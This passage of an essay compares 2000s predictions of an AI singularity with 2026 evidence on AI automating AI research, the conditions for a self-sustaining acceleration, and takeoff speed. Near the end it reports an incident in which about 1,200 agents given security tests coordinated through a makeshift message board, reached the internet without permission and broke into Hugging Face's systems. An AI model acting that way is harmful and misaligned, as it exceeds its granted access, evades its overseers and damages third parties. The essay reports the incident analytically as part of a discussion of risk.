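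The forecasts without a reported condition are the easiest to judge, and all of them failed. Yudkowsky's guess did badly despite its wide range, because 2020 also passed without an AI beyond human level. Novamente's partial success in teaching an animated figure to fetch a ball shows little, because that was the cheapest and easiest stage of its plan. The forecasters did much better on hardware, and the supercomputer Kurzweil predicted arrived only a year late.

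### What became of the projects

In 2008 Goertzel released part of Novamente's software as the basis of OpenCog, an open-source project. He later moved to Hong Kong, became chief scientist of the company that made the talking robot Sophia, and in 2017 helped found SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI services. SingularityNET raised about $36 million that December by selling digital tokens.

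SingularityNET's fundraising is the nearest thing to a test of Goertzel's claim that he only lacked money. He had once hoped for amazing results from $1.5 million a year for three years. SingularityNET raised eight times that total, but OpenCog still did not produce a human-level AI in the years that followed. This is a poor test because the money came ten years late and also had to pay for the marketplace, but the result makes lack of funds a less convincing explanation than it was in 2010.

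The Singularity Institute never built its seed AI or finished its programming language, Flare. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky concluded that nobody knew how to give such a program safe goals, and that this problem had to be solved first. The institute missed its 2010 target partly because the people who set the target no longer thought it was safe to try building the AI. The institute turned to theory, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and by 2024 was mainly warning the public and policymakers about more powerful AI.

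Voss's company turned its technology into a service that answered telephone calls for businesses. The most successful project from this social circle was DeepMind, which Legg cofounded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. DeepMind started as a small team whose stated goal was general intelligence, but its best-known successes used large neural networks and Google's computers.

### How capable AI arose

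AlexNet learned by backpropagation, which Bostrom had doubted would work for large networks. Over the next decade, researchers found that bigger networks trained on more data kept improving. The best-known networks learned to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, without anyone having to write down the rules of grammar or a theory of common sense. Developers then trained them further with human feedback and on problems whose answers a computer could check.

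This took far more computing power than anyone had in 2007. The table gives the approximate number of operations used in training, and how long they would have taken on Roadrunner, the fastest computer of 2008, at a constant 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| System | Year | Operations used in training | Time on Roadrunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 8 minutes |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | Nearly 10 years |
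| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ (an outside estimate) | Over 600 years |

Goertzel and Bukatin had thought existing computers were powerful enough, and for *running* a capable AI this was more reasonable than it appears from the table. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each word or piece of a word, so Roadrunner could in principle have produced nearly 3,000 of them a second. GPT-3 was not a human-level AI, but it wrote far better English than any program of 2008. The hardware forecasts also relied on brain-based estimates of the computing power needed to run a mind. These left out the computing power needed to train one, which turned out to be the larger obstacle.

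Better methods would have helped a great deal. The cost of training a model to match GPT-2, which came out in 2019, has fallen 700-fold in seven years, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026). If the same saving applied to GPT-3, Roadrunner could have trained it in about five days. So the main thing missing in 2008 was arguably insight, as McCarthy had thought.

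But researchers needed a lot of computing power to get those insights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 per cent into final training runs. Some of the improvements also help only in very large models, so a team with small computers might have tried them and seen no benefit. A small team in 2008 would have had to guess the right methods without being able to test them at the scale where they work.

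The belief in small teams was still partly right. Three people built AlexNet on hardware that a hobbyist could buy, and Goertzel's prediction that one exciting result would revive interest in general AI within five to fifteen years looks accurate in hindsight. He was wrong about the design and the cost. He had thought $10 million a year would be ample, but the leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues write that these companies are spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

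### How much AI now contributes to AI research

The singularity did not arrive in 2009 or 2012, but that doesn't show how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research. Some direct evidence on this has appeared since 2025, mostly from companies measuring themselves.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work has changed. Until 2023, its staff wrote code and documents much as people at other technology companies did. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used "agents", programs that can write and edit whole files without step-by-step instructions. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026.

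Writing code is only part of research. A broader measure is the share of research and development that AI "leads", meaning that it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic put this share at 1 per cent in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. The company used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures warrant some caution, but only a very large measurement error could produce such a rise. Anthropic's September figures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

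These two findings are compatible, because research can only go as fast as its slowest necessary step. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI eliminates that half, the researcher can finish at most twice as much work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking code has already become the constraint at Anthropic, because people can't review code as fast as Claude, the company's AI, writes it. Checking limits the speedup just as the factory year does in the doubling series, except that AI may also learn to do the checking.

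Other measures of AI's contribution vary widely:

- In a 2026 survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR, people said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's researchers put their own gain at about fourfold in the spring of 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate.
- The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

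The largest number, an eightfold increase in code, is the least direct measure of useful research, since the extra code may not contain proportionally more good ideas. Self-reports can also be unreliable. An early 2025 METR experiment found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

Spending is another indirect measure. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day in late August. Most of the increase came in a few weeks, and he guessed that researchers had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The company evidently thinks the work is worth paying for, but the chart doesn't show how much faster the research went.

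There is also evidence about the quality of the work. In one Anthropic test, AI and human researchers each chose the next step in a research project. Anthropic's 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and a model from April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. Another team's automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards are somewhat lower than at a main conference. But Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced people solve in hours or days.

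*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found the existing evidence insufficient to measure automated AI research or forecast its course, partly because nearly all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to publish. The evidence is still better than in 2007, when there was no automated AI research to measure.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

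Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI is to a "self-sustaining acceleration". They define this as progress that AI can keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In their model it happens when

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

They set the first factor at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms had both been roughly tripling every year. For the third, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark tests into a single score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant *e*) adds about 6.5 points, so the third factor is 6.5. The middle factor therefore has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point of capability must raise the productivity of AI research by at least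 about 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual gain per point, they compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the more recent Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI gave researchers no benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them nearly twelve times as productive.

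The uncertainty in the inputs is large enough to reverse the conclusion that AI is below the threshold. One published estimate is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still only triples, the first factor becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the calculated 9 per cent, putting AI above it. But if AI has only doubled productivity, each point was worth about 4 per cent, and AI would be below the threshold on either estimate of algorithmic progress.

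The middle factor also seems to be growing. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had increased a hundredfold in six months. In a METR (2026) note, two of the nine authors said that several bottlenecks might make an acceleration fade, but that they had no overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if an acceleration starts, it may not last. AI might become excellent at one part of the work, such as making code run efficiently on a chip, and soon have little left to improve there. If a piece of code already uses half of the chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They also think AI could improve faster and faster in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics,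 while improving slowly at messier work. The owners of such a system would see something like a hard takeoff in their laboratories, though the wider economy might change little.

Chan and colleagues published their own assessment on 28 September 2026. Their paper matters partly because its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three authors. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Chan and colleagues think the threshold for one has not been reached but is probably getting close. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers should not count as separate confirmations.

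Chan and colleagues also mention a trend that could be used to predict a date. The length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that would take an expert several months. Unlike Moravec's charts, which tracked computer speed, this trend tracks what AI can do. The forecast is still extrapolated from a couple of years of data, and it might fail for specific reasons. For example, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support the present rate of progress beyond 2028, so AI will have to learn more from its own attempts. This works well when a program can test the result in seconds, but much less well in biology.

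Forecasters disagree about what to expect. In August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that the growth rate of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent, and people with strong forecasting records said 8 per cent. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These are different events, since an AI could build a successor without tripling that growth rate.

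It may be hard to tell when the threshold has been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback with a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement in later generations, and below 1 the effect dies away. An infection can spread exponentially while there are still few cases, and in the model AI progress can likewise become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be fast without being self-amplifying, for instance because companies keep buying more chips.

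### Which kind of takeoff this looks like

So far, events have looked more like a gradual takeoff. Fourteen years have passed since AlexNet, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have had time to write rules for advanced AI. Competing companies are also close together. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026 the leading models from four companies were within 25 points of one another in a rating based on people's preferences. Anthropic and OpenAI were 22 points apart, which means people would prefer the higher-rated model about 53 per cent of the time. The rating doesn't measure skill at AI research and leaves out unreleased models, but such small gaps are hard to reconcile with one project pulling far ahead.

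A believer in a hard takeoff would have expected some of this anyway. Yudkowsky had allowed for years of ordinary work before a takeoff, so slow progress beforehand is not evidence against fast progress afterward. But the leading projects are now large, expensive and famous, which counts against the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario.

The warning time may also shrink. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems that are best at research and coding to themselves. The products the public sees could then be much less capable than the systems doing the research.

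An incident in 2026 somewhat resembled Vinge's idea of trouble starting as the side effect of an innocent experiment. OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of computer security tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident shows that AI can escape its makers' control before it is superintelligent, but it was not a takeoff of any kind because the agents did not redesign themselves.

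Paul Christiano, who had long expected a relatively gradual takeoff, has also become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This does not necessarily mean he now expects a faster takeoff, since people could also lose control during a gradual one.

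Hardly anyone in the 2000s foresaw the order in which AI would acquire its abilities. Language models learned to discuss abstract ideas from text, without the virtual childhood that Novamente had planned, while robots still struggled with housework. Hall had expected AI to do the work of secretaries and truck drivers before that of programmers, but programming was among the first skilled jobs that AI could largely do. This weakens his case for a slow start, because programming is one of the jobs that contribute to AI development.

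The part of Yudkowsky's 1999 plan that he dropped within about a year may be the closest match to what happened. He was wrong about the architecture, the date and the role of volunteers. But as in his plan for Aicore, companies now pay for AI that helps programmers, and the AI industry spends the money on more chips and research.

The uneven order in which AI has gained abilities also makes it hard to say when a takeoff starts. The usual definitions measure it from human-level AI, as if a system reached that level in everything at about the same time. The AI of 2026 is better than experts at some research tasks and fails at others that they can do, so two people could agree on every test result and still date the start of a takeoff years apart.

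The meaning of "singularity" is still unclear. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading AI developers believed the singularity had arrived, and defined it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. Even a modest speed-up of AI research would meet that definition, but the people who predicted a singularity around 2009 or 2012 expected a much larger change.
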